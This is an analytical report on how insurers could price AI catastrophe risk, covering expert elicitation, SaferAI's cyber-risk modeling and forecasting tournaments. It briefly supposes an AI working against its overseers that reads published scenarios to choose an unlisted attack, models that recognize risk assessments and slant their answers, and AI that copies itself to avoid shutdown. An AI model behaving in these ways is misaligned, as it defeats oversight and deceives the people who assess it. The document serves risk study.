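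The 2017 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the cost of NotPetya fell on property policies that did not mention cyberattacks, and those claims do not count in the cyber loss ratio. The drugmaker Merck sought $1.4 billion under such policies. Insurers may now have the same problem with policies that do not mention AI. Trout also acknowledges that cyber insurers used exclusions and lower limits to protect themselves from catastrophes, so a good loss ratio shows only that the premium was enough for what the policies covered.

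Cyber insurers' loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and they raised premiums quickly. Trout attributes the losses to the pandemic, when staff moved to home networks that their employers had not secured and criminals exploited people's fear and their reliance on official announcements. He therefore counts the losses as a failure to foresee a pandemic's effects, not a failure to price cyber risk. But insurers knew about ransomware well before 2020, so the losses could just as well count as a mistake about a known risk. Loss ratios and premiums later returned to earlier levels. Insurers could correct the price because claims arrived quickly and in large numbers, which would not happen with an AI catastrophe expected once in centuries.

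Life insurers coped fairly well with the pandemic because they had records of past epidemics and models of how diseases spread, and regulators in some countries required them to hold capital for a pandemic. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income did much worse, because they had not expected long lockdowns. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them.

### Recognized and unrecognized risks

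Trout concludes from these cases that insurers price a risk competently if they have recognized it, even when its probability is uncertain, and fail badly when they have not thought of it. The table also shows what help insurers had in each case.

| Risk | Did insurers recognize it? | Data or protection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Yes | Low limits, a shared pool, government cover above it | Profitable |
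| Cyberattacks up to 2019 | Yes | Frequent claims, exclusions, low limits | Profitable |
| Deaths in a pandemic | Yes | Mortality records, disease models, capital rules | Manageable losses |
| Business closures in a pandemic | Mostly not | Exclusions that often failed in court | Heavy losses |
| Terrorism before 2001 | Yes, but not on such a scale | Almost none | $32.5 billion loss |
| Terrorism since 2002 | Yes | Federal backstop, limits on exposure | No large test |

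In every successful case, insurers had good data or strong protection, so these cases do not show that recognizing a risk is enough. If insurers had sold unlimited nuclear cover at the same prices, one bad accident might have bankrupted them.

Terrorism before 2001 also fits the theory poorly. British insurers moved to exclude terrorism after the Irish Republican Army bombed London's financial district in 1992, and the British government agreed to carry most of the extreme losses. In 1993, a bomb in the garage of the World Trade Center cost insurers about $800 million in 2005 dollars. American insurers knew that terrorists attacked office buildings, but they continued to cover the risk without charging for it because they underestimated how large an attack could be. Insurers today recognize AI catastrophe as a category, but they could also underestimate its size or how many of their policies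 one event would trigger.

### Expert judgment for new liability risks

In 2016, Guy Carpenter recommended structured expert judgment by name for new liability risks that have neither data nor a usable model. Its *Reserving and Capital Setting* describes how an analyst interviews a panel of experts to obtain loss scenarios, each with a likelihood and a cost. These scenarios become points on an artificial loss curve, which shows how likely the insurer is to lose more than any given amount in a year. The spread of the experts' answers gives a range around the curve.

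Suppose a panel produces three independent scenarios for an insurer's AI policies:

| Scenario | Chance per year | Cost to the insurer | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in a common hiring tool | 1 in 50 | $100 million | $2 million |
| Failure of a widely used medical model | 1 in 200 | $500 million | $2.5 million |
| Failure of a model used across many industries | 1 in 1,000 | $2 billion | $2 million |

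The chance of losing at least $2 billion in a year is 0.1%, at least $500 million about 0.6%, and at least $100 million about 2.6%. The expected annual loss is $6.5 million. If the true chance of the largest loss were 1%, the expected annual loss would be $24.5 million, nearly four times as much.

Guy Carpenter does not explain how to test or weight the experts, and it gives no example of a premium calculated this way. It warns that one event could cause losses in several branches of insurance and in the insurer's own investments, and that past data contain almost no examples of this. Liability claims can take decades to arrive. Insurers were still raising their estimates for asbestos long after they had sold the policies, partly because courts kept changing what they owed. A panel judging AI risk may therefore have to estimate when claims will arrive as well as how large they will be. Its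 loss curve will also leave out any event that nobody thought to include in the scenarios.

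## Turning AI catastrophe into questions experts can answer

Asking a panel of experts "What is the chance of an AI catastrophe?" is of little use to an underwriter, the person at an insurer who decides whether to accept a risk and at what price. One expert may take the question to mean human extinction this century, and another a $1 billion cyberattack next year. If they answer 5% and 20%, nobody can tell whether they disagree about AI or just read the question differently. An insurer cannot base a premium on either answer, because it usually sells insurance for a year at a time and pays only for losses its policies cover.

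### What a priceable question specifies

An underwriter needs the question to name an event, a period, whoever would be liable, and a sum of money.

| Element | Vague version | Priceable version |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A catastrophe | Criminals use a particular developer's AI model to attack other companies' computer systems |
| Period | None | The attack begins in 2027 |
| Who would be liable | Nobody in particular | The developer, under a court judgment or a settlement |
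| Loss | Catastrophic | The developer owes at least $50 million |

The question should cover the same period as the policy, because lawsuits take years. Some policies cover events that happen during the policy year, whenever the claim arrives, and others cover claims that customers report during that year.

Liability can change the estimate more than any other factor. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an attack that causes $1 billion of damage. If the victims can prove the AI model's role half the time, and courts hold the developer responsible in a fifth of those cases, the developer's insurer faces a 0.2% chance of a claim, while an insurer that covers the victims faces the full 2%.

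A question can also be too exact. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) reprints one of the US Treasury's terrorism scenarios, which gives the street corner in Atlanta, the hour, the bomb's size, the amount of radioactive material and the wind direction. That detail helps insurers work out their losses, which is all the Treasury asks for. But the chance of an attack on that corner at that hour is practically zero. To get a useful probability, the analyst would have to ask about a class of attacks, such as any radioactive bomb in a large American city, and use the Atlanta scenario only to estimate what a typical one would cost.

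### SaferAI's method

In December 2025, the research organization SaferAI published a method for breaking such questions into smaller ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the method's six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies them to nine kinds of cyberattack.

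The analysts began by choosing scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. They kept nine of the 560 possible combinations, favoring attacks that had been common and dropping those that were unrealistic, nearly identical to another, or unlikely to benefit from AI. In one of the nine, criminals break into a small company through its internet-facing software, lock its files and threaten to publish them.

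They then turn each scenario into a formula:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

If 50 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and a success costs the victim $1.5 million, the expected damage is $15 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected damage triples to $45 million.

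The success rate comes from a chain of steps, such as getting into the network, moving through it and stealing data. The analysts take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts attackers' objectives into 14 types, and keep only those whose failure would stop the attack. If the attacker needs every step, the chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

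The third step is to fill in the formula for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. The analysts use reports from police, government agencies and security companies, and a specialist checks the numbers. They tested this check by giving one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of them falsified, and the reviewer disputed all three. Cybersecurity has records to check against, but there is no such baseline for an AI system that escapes human control.

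The analysts next chose two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, as indicators of what AI can do: Cybench, with 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. They arranged the tasks by difficulty. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a benchmark score is an input to a risk estimate and not a measure of risk, because it leaves out attackers' motives and victims' defenses. A benchmark also can't tell models apart once they solve every task, and Claude 4.5 already solved about 60% of Cybench in 2025. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which many attacks depend on.

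Experts then connect the indicators to the formula. For each step in the chain, the analyst picks a benchmark task and asks the experts how likely the attackers would be to succeed if this were the hardest task their AI could reliably solve. The analyst repeats the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. The experts follow the IDEA protocol, and forecasting specialists question their reasoning during the group discussion. Each IDEA estimate consists of four numbers, so a chain with twelve uncertain probabilities and five tasks for each would require 240 numbers from each expert in each of the two rounds.

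Finally, a computer simulates the loss by picking one expert at random, drawing a value for each part of the formula from that expert's ranges, and multiplying the values. It repeats this many times. Every expert is equally likely to be picked, so the result is a linear pool with equal weights. SaferAI does not weight its experts by performance, but its approach could make seed questions easier to find. Researchers sometimes run trials that measure how much an AI model helps novices with a hacking task, and SaferAI hopes to predict the results of such trials. An insurer could ask its panel to make the same predictions and score them against the results.

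Nine human experts completed the process for one of the nine scenarios. They differed much more over the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than over probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. They also differed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so their estimates were least certain for the most capable AI. In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated damage was higher with the AI of 2025 than without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

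SaferAI counts damage to victims regardless of who pays, so an insurer would have to add a step to the chain for liability. Catastrophe insurers face a further problem because the experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about average damage, not how much damage varies between attacks. Suppose 999 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $1 billion. The average is about $2 million, and a simulation that assigns $2 million to every attack gets the total right but never produces a $1 billion loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the methodology paper that using averages this way probably understates the risk when a few losses are enormous, and recommend modeling the tail separately.

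### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose criminals want to use an AI model to reach many companies through one software supplier. This takes three steps, and a panel gives each step a 10% chance of success.

| Step | Chance taken alone | Chance once the earlier steps have succeeded |
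|---|---|---|
| Get the AI model to help despite its safeguards | 10% | 10% |
| Break into the supplier | 10% | 32.5% |
| Reach the supplier's customers before anyone notices | 10% | 51.5% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The middle column treats the steps as independent. The right-hand column assumes that one attacker in ten is highly skilled and has a 55% chance at each step, while the rest have a 5% chance. The average chance at each step is still 10%, because 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%. But an attacker who gets through the first step is more likely than not to be one of the skilled ones, and so has a better chance at the next. The chance of completing all three is:

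0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ ≈ 1.7%

That is about 1 in 60 instead of 1 in 1,000. With one attempt a year and a $50 million policy limit, the expected annual loss is about $840,000 instead of $50,000, even though no expert changed their estimate for any step.

Assuming independence instead overstates the risk when attackers have alternative routes to the same goal. If either of two routes is enough and each has a 10% chance of working, independence gives a 19% chance that at least one works. With the same mix of skilled and unskilled attackers, the chance is about 17%, because attackers who fail on one route tend to fail on the other.

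SaferAI rightly asks its experts for the chance of each step given success in the earlier ones. Experts may still answer with the figure in the middle column, since few people would work out how much an early success reveals about an attacker. SaferAI also does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. If 10 attackers with a 1% chance each and 30 attackers with a 3% chance each are equally likely scenarios, the expected number of successes is 0.5, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance of success gives 0.4.

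Asking experts how every pair of quantities is related would take too long. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. It points out that a model with five quantities has 10 pairs that could be related, and one with ten has 45. Most current models of AI risk assume the quantities are independent, even though an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. A practical compromise is to ask about one shared cause. In the example, experts would estimate what share of attackers are skilled, and how skilled and unskilled attackers would do at each step.

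### Keeping scenario writers and underwriters apart

SaferAI chose scenarios that mostly resemble past attacks. Carpenter and colleagues want to add events that nobody has seen. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. They propose an institution that would keep moving events from the third group into the second, a process they call dark speculation.

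One team, which could belong to an insurer, a nonprofit or a government agency, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it in New York subway cars. A separate group of underwriters reads the story and estimates its yearly probability and cost. The first team adds these estimates to those for earlier scenarios and real events, publishes the new total and writes another story.

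The loss model is a standard one in insurance, the compound Poisson process. Catastrophes of a given type arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes a loss of random size with mean ξ and standard deviation σ. The expected loss for one year is frequency times severity, as before, or λ × ξ. The model also gives the spread of the yearly loss:

variance of the loss = λ × (σ² + ξ²)

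Suppose underwriters expect the event once in 200 years, with an average loss of $500 million and a standard deviation of also $500 million. The expected loss is $2.5 million a year. The variance formula gives a standard deviation of $50 million, 20 times the expected loss. Carpenter and colleagues also include small, continuous losses in their full model, but not in the speculation exercise.

They prove that an analyst who does not speculate will underestimate the risk. In the example, if that analyst notices only a fifth of the danger, the estimate will be $2 million a year too low. But the proof measures the gap against the underwriters' own figures, so unless those figures are about right, it does not show that speculation improves the estimate.

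Carpenter and colleagues want some people to write the scenarios and others to estimate their probabilities, because a vivid story can make a remote danger look likely. People often judge a detailed story more probable than a vague one, although each added detail can only make it less probable. Writers who have spent weeks on a scenario may also want others to take it seriously. Underwriters who had no part in writing it are freer to say that its probability is close to zero. The paper's model requires the underwriters' correction to outweigh the alarm that the story adds to the overall estimate. Carpenter and colleagues assume, without offering evidence, that underwriters make smaller errors about larger calamities. The history of terrorism cover before 2001 gives reason to doubt this, since underwriters then underestimated how large an attack could be.

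Touzet and colleagues appear to recommend the opposite, since they criticize existing work for treating scenarios and estimates separately and want the two tightly connected. The proposals are compatible, though, because Touzet and colleagues address how analysts build a scenario, and Carpenter and colleagues address who estimates it. One team could write a scenario as a chain of steps that people can estimate, and another could supply the numbers. The underwriters would need a way to ask the writers what a step means without hearing how likely the writers think it is.

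Writing out the steps also shows where someone could have stopped the catastrophe. In the subway example, a developer that monitored its AI model for suspicious requests could have alerted the authorities. Underwriters could estimate the probability with and without that monitoring, and the insurer could offer a discount for it.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the loss model. It assumes that one catastrophe does not make another more likely, but attackers may strike repeatedly once they discover a new vulnerability. An AI system working against its overseers might also read the published scenarios and choose a method not included in them, so some scenarios might have to stay secret. That would make it harder for other insurers to check the estimates.

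### Missing scenarios

No list of scenarios is complete, so adding up the losses on the list gives a lower bound. Participants at the workshop thought that many current methods produce estimates of this kind. A lower bound can be good enough for ranking safeguards, because the best safeguard against the listed attacks may also be the best one overall. But it is a poor basis for a premium, since the insurer also pays for events missing from the list.

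An insurer could cover only the events it has named and estimated, as some property policies cover fire and theft but not every kind of damage. That would make the price easier to defend but leave customers uninsured against the surprises that worry them. It could instead cover everything and add a charge for scenarios missing from its list, though the size of that charge would again be a matter of judgment.

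The gaps are probably larger outside cybersecurity. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent of the MITRE catalog for biological attacks or loss of control, so a team would have to define the steps as well as estimate their probabilities. Murray and colleagues believe their method would work for those risks too, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

### Language models as stand-in experts

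Workshop participants considered human specialists the most valid source of estimates, but said that few people understand both AI and the field where the harm would occur, such as virology or network security. They thought that estimates from people without both kinds of knowledge would mean little. SaferAI has therefore tried replacing its experts with a language model. It gave the model detailed profiles of five cybersecurity specialists, such as the leader of a team that stages mock attacks on large companies, and averaged the five answers.

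Murray and colleagues could compare the simulated experts with the nine human ones for one scenario. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts usually gave lower figures for the number of attacks and the damage. Their estimate of total risk was therefore lower, and the gap grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Their ranges were also narrower. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but an insurer that used the cheaper simulated panel would have charged less, especially for the more capable AI systems that worry insurers most.

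Other tests are only partly reassuring. When SaferAI changed the benchmark, the simulated experts' estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. In another test, the simulated experts agreed closely with only one of two groups of human experts. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the simulated estimates are coherent and plausible but that no one has shown them to be accurate.

Five profiles of one model also aren't five independent experts, because they share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes. Using several different models helps somewhat. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, seven models answered difficult multiple-choice exam questions. A simple average of their probabilities picked the right answer 83.8% of the time, and weights based on seed questions raised this to 87.8%. The best single model scored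 88.0% alone. Exam questions have known answers, so the result is weak evidence of how well such a panel would judge an event that has never happened.

Another objection is that using an AI model to estimate AI risk is circular. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models might recognize a risk assessment and slant their answers. Even without intending to, a model can repeat claims about AI from its training data, many of them written by people with strong views on the subject. An insurer that used a developer's model to set that developer's premium would also face a conflict of interest. It could use a competitor's model instead, but the competitor may have trained it on much of the same text.

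Seed questions would expose some of these faults if the answers came out after the model's training ended. But as with human experts, they would not reveal a bias that affects only the target answer. Because human experts are scarce, Jackson and colleagues do not reject simulated ones, but they recommend using them with human oversight. Regulators may also trust a model's estimate less than a person's, even if both are equally accurate.

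### Choosing the panel

Many of the people who know the most about the leading AI models work for the companies that build them, which are the companies an insurer would cover. These employees may own shares, and their employer would benefit from a low risk estimate. Other experts, such as researchers whose funding depends on concern about AI, may have reasons to give a high estimate.

The linear pool responds very differently to these two biases. Suppose all ten members of a panel believe that the chance of a loss is 1 in 100. If eight of them work for insured companies and report 1 in 1,000, the equal-weight average falls from 1% to 0.28%, and the expected loss falls by 72%. If just one member reported 1 in 1,000, the average would fall only to 0.91%, but one member who exaggerated to 50% would raise it to 5.9%. An insurer therefore has to worry if most of the panel has an interest in low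 numbers, or if even one member has an interest in high ones.

Excluding developers' employees may be possible for cyberattacks. The SaferAI study was written by people at organizations such as Cisco, RAND and Harvard, including several security specialists, and none of them works at a leading AI developer. Excluding employees would be harder for loss of control, where much of the evidence comes from tests inside the companies. Some workshop participants suggested that developers build the first version of a risk model and that independent evaluators then challenge it. An insurer could divide the work similarly. Employees would explain how the system works and present incident records and test results, and outsiders would give the probabilities.

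The outsiders would then depend on what the developer chose to show them. Participants noted that developers tend to publicize their successes but not their failures. Insurers have some leverage that researchers lack, because in many places they can cancel a policy or refuse a claim if the customer concealed important facts. Participants also thought that an organization should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. By the same reasoning, the developer should not choose the panel. The analyst could draw names at random from a list of qualified people.

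Employees who do take part need some protection. A written statement that an employer's product has a 1-in-50 chance of causing a disaster could end a career or become evidence in a lawsuit. The analyst could publish the members' names and their answers separately, and let only the regulator or an auditor see who gave which answer. On a panel of nine, colleagues may still recognize someone's reasoning, so the analyst would also have to edit the published reasons. Workshop participants raised a similar worry about organizations that disclose a danger before anyone has fixed it, and suggested legal protection for those that do so in good faith.

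SaferAI's method takes each expert up to a month of part-time work per scenario. If that means ten days at $2,000 a day, a panel of nine costs $180,000 per scenario, and nine scenarios cost about $1.6 million. A policy with a $50 million limit and a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a full loss has an expected loss of only $50,000 a year. The expense makes sense if an insurer sells hundreds of such policies or if several insurers share it, much as ISO supplied terrorism loss costs to many insurers.

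A larger panel would cost more and would be hard to fill with people who know both fields. The analyst could instead divide the questions, so that AI specialists estimate what the model can do, security specialists estimate whether defenses would hold, and lawyers estimate who would have to pay. But Murray and colleagues warn that experts who estimate small parts of a chain may each imagine a different attack, and the combined figure would then not describe any possible attack. SaferAI reduces this problem by keeping the same experts for a whole scenario. Specialists on a mixed panel could first agree on one description of the attack, then see the answers to earlier steps before estimating their own.

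## How far experts disagree about AI catastrophe and whether track records can settle it

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organization that studies prediction, has repeatedly surveyed subject specialists and superforecasters about AI catastrophe. Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record of predicting political and economic events, mostly within two years. An insurer could recruit either group for a panel, but their typical estimates for the worst events differ by factors of about six to 200. Performance weights could settle the disagreement only if experts who do well on seed questions also judge catastrophes better.

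### The newest panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of its ninth survey, run in May and June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among specialists, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. Specialists and superforecasters also thought that, if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would come by 2031. Together these answers imply a chance of about 16% to 18% by 2031, or roughly 3% to 4% a year.

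The two expert groups almost agree on this event, with the superforecasters slightly more worried. An insurer could not use the figure directly, because fifty deaths caused by a military AI system would count and few commercial policies would pay for them.

The panel also considered a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median specialist's estimate depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

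| Pace of AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the specialists gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 without assuming any particular pace.

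A panel of 272 AI experts gave far higher numbers in late 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method to collect their estimates for 24 types of AI risk. Assuming organizations and governments add no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. Even with cost-effective safeguards, they put every risk above 5%.

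Part of the gap between 21.5% and 0.3% comes from the definition. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of losses, or comparable harm to things like democracy. They also reported the mean answer, which a few high estimates can pull up, and they caution that their figures are beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. But the definition probably does not explain the whole gap. The institute's event has the same $100 billion threshold and a much lower one for deaths, yet its panel put the chance from all kinds of AI at about 16% to 18% by 2031. Saeri's experts gave more than that to each of two separate risks. Either they had a lot of intangible harm in mind, or they were more pessimistic.

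Estimates can depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard that answered nearly the same question before a talk. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and AI had improved since the 2023 survey.

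### The 2022 tournament

The fullest comparison of specialists and superforecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. They forecast AI, nuclear, biological and climate risks, worked in teams, and wrote out their reasons. The organizers paid prizes for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so on long-range questions the organizers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. The table gives the median estimates for AI from a post the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar.

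| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 30 AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans survive | 29 AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The ratio between the two groups' estimates is largest for the nearest date, which matters most for a one-year policy. The specialists' estimate of a catastrophe was about six times the superforecasters' for 2100 but 35 times for 2030. If the risk is spread evenly over the eight years to the end of 2030, the specialists' 0.35% is about 1 in 2,300 a year and the superforecasters' 0.01% is about 1 in 80,000. For a policy with a $50 million limit, the expected loss would be about $22,000 a year on the specialists' figure and $600 on the superforecasters'.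 No insurer is likely to survive a disaster of this size, so the calculation only shows how the disagreement would affect a price.

Individuals differed far more than the group medians did. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted each participant's estimate of AI extinction by 2100 into a yearly rate. After he removed the seven people who answered exactly zero, the 95th percentile was about 1 in 170 a year, 489,000 times the 5th percentile of about 1 in 83 million. At those rates, the expected loss on a $50 million limit would range from 60 cents to nearly $300,000 a year.

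The experts may also have been an unusually worried sample, since those who thought the subject far-fetched had little reason to spend months on it. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

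The wording of the question also affected answers, at least among the public. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 30 million. One of the institute's staff thought specialists and superforecasters would be less sensitive to wording, because they had firmer views or more practice with probability. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an estimate by a factor of 1,500. An insurer could test for the effect cheaply by asking half its panel for percentages and the other half for odds.

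### Why months of argument changed few minds

Neither side persuaded the other much during four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they do not expect events to prove them wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

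Several participants blamed the format, in which they had argued through written comments, often waited more than a week for a reply, and barely knew their teammates. In April and May 2023 the institute tried a more intensive format with 22 people. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were specialists worried about AI, whom the study's funder and the effective altruism community had recommended. They read each other's material and talked online and by video for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant spent 31.

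The two groups learned to summarize each other's arguments well, but they still disagreed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the skeptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe here means extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the new attention politicians and the public paid to AI after the release of GPT-4. Poor communication therefore explains little of the disagreement, and an insurer should not expect a workshop to remove it.

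Superforecasters and specialists both put the chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 at about 90%, so their main dispute was not about whether powerful AI will arrive. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labor would exist by 2070. Under the same assumption, specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

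The skeptics and the worried participants disagree about how AI would cause the disaster and how soon. Skeptics in the tournament argued that killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and others would fight back. They also expected regulators to keep AI away from critical systems. The worried participants replied that AI has many possible methods and might need only one to work, and that companies would hand over critical systems to save money. In the 2023 study, skeptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. The groups gave similar probabilities of a severe outcome over the next thousand years, 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the worried group, but differed greatly on timing. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main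 force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. The price of a one-year policy is very sensitive to that difference.

The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the answer was expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities were weak cruxes.

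### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, clean energy and AI progress. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

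Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each had given to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions on long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
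| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists in each field expected faster change than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI, where change was fast, but less accurate on climate technology. In 2024, machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million tonnes and the specialists' 0.60 million.

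Individual specialists and superforecasters easily beat educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, several times the gap between the groups, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. For an insurer, pooling a panel's answers therefore looks more valuable than choosing between the two kinds of expert.

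The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### What performance weights would do to the price

If experts' scores on seed questions are unrelated to their risk estimates, performance weights still change the price, but mostly by luck. Suppose nine members of a panel put the chance of a full-limit loss at 1 in 10,000 and one puts it at 1 in 10. The equal-weight average is about 1%, so the expected loss on a $50 million limit is about $500,000. Suppose also that the best cut-off leaves two experts with equal weight, as it nearly did for the ice sheets. There is a 20% chance that the expert who said 1 in 10 is one of the two, which makes the expected loss about $2.5 million; otherwise it is $5,000. The average over many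 panels would be the same as with equal weights, but an insurer has only one panel to price from.

Accurate forecasters could know more than others about catastrophe even if the correlation between accuracy and the level of the estimate is near zero. If the true risk lay in the middle of the range, accurate forecasters might cluster around it while inaccurate ones scattered above and below, and the correlation would be zero. Comparing the spread of estimates among the most and least accurate participants would test this, but the institute's summary gives the median for each quarter of participants, ranked by accuracy, and not the spread.

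Someone who favors performance weights could also object, with some justification, that 38 questions are too few. Scores on a few dozen questions are partly luck, which weakens the observed correlation between accuracy and risk estimates. If half the variation in scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would look like 0.21. A study of 169 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about that size, but with only the 30 AI specialists, the correlation would need to be about 0.49 for the same chance. The tournament therefore makes a strong link unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. Even a modest link would not settle much, because at a correlation of 0.3, accuracy accounts for only 9% of the variation in people's risk estimates.

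Few of the 38 questions concerned harm, and a person might judge attackers and safeguards well but be poor at predicting exam scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 people, most of them early in their careers, who forecast the year's developments around the end of 2024. Their median was close on most benchmarks, but they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. They also expected three AI companies' combined annualized revenue to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. This supports treating the prediction of test scores and the prediction of AI's consequences as different skills, even over a single year. It gives an insurer a reason to write seed questions about harm, but no reason to expect good scores on those questions to carry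 over to catastrophe.

Insurers need an estimate for next year, so the long horizon is less of an excuse for them than for philosophers. Waiting will not supply the missing evidence either. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, but the superforecasters gave a 99.99% probability to no catastrophe by then and the specialists gave 99.65%. If none happens, the evidence will favor the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.003 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 880 such periods without a catastrophe, or some 7,000 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about forecasts of AI that matches human abilities, for which no expert has a track record.

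Another way to keep performance weights would be to score people only on AI, where the specialists did better. The four results in the table would favor the specialists by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they share a cause, the pace of AI progress. If they amount to a single surprise, the ratio is between 2 and 3 to 1. The specialists' lead has lasted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters underestimated progress most and AI experts less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

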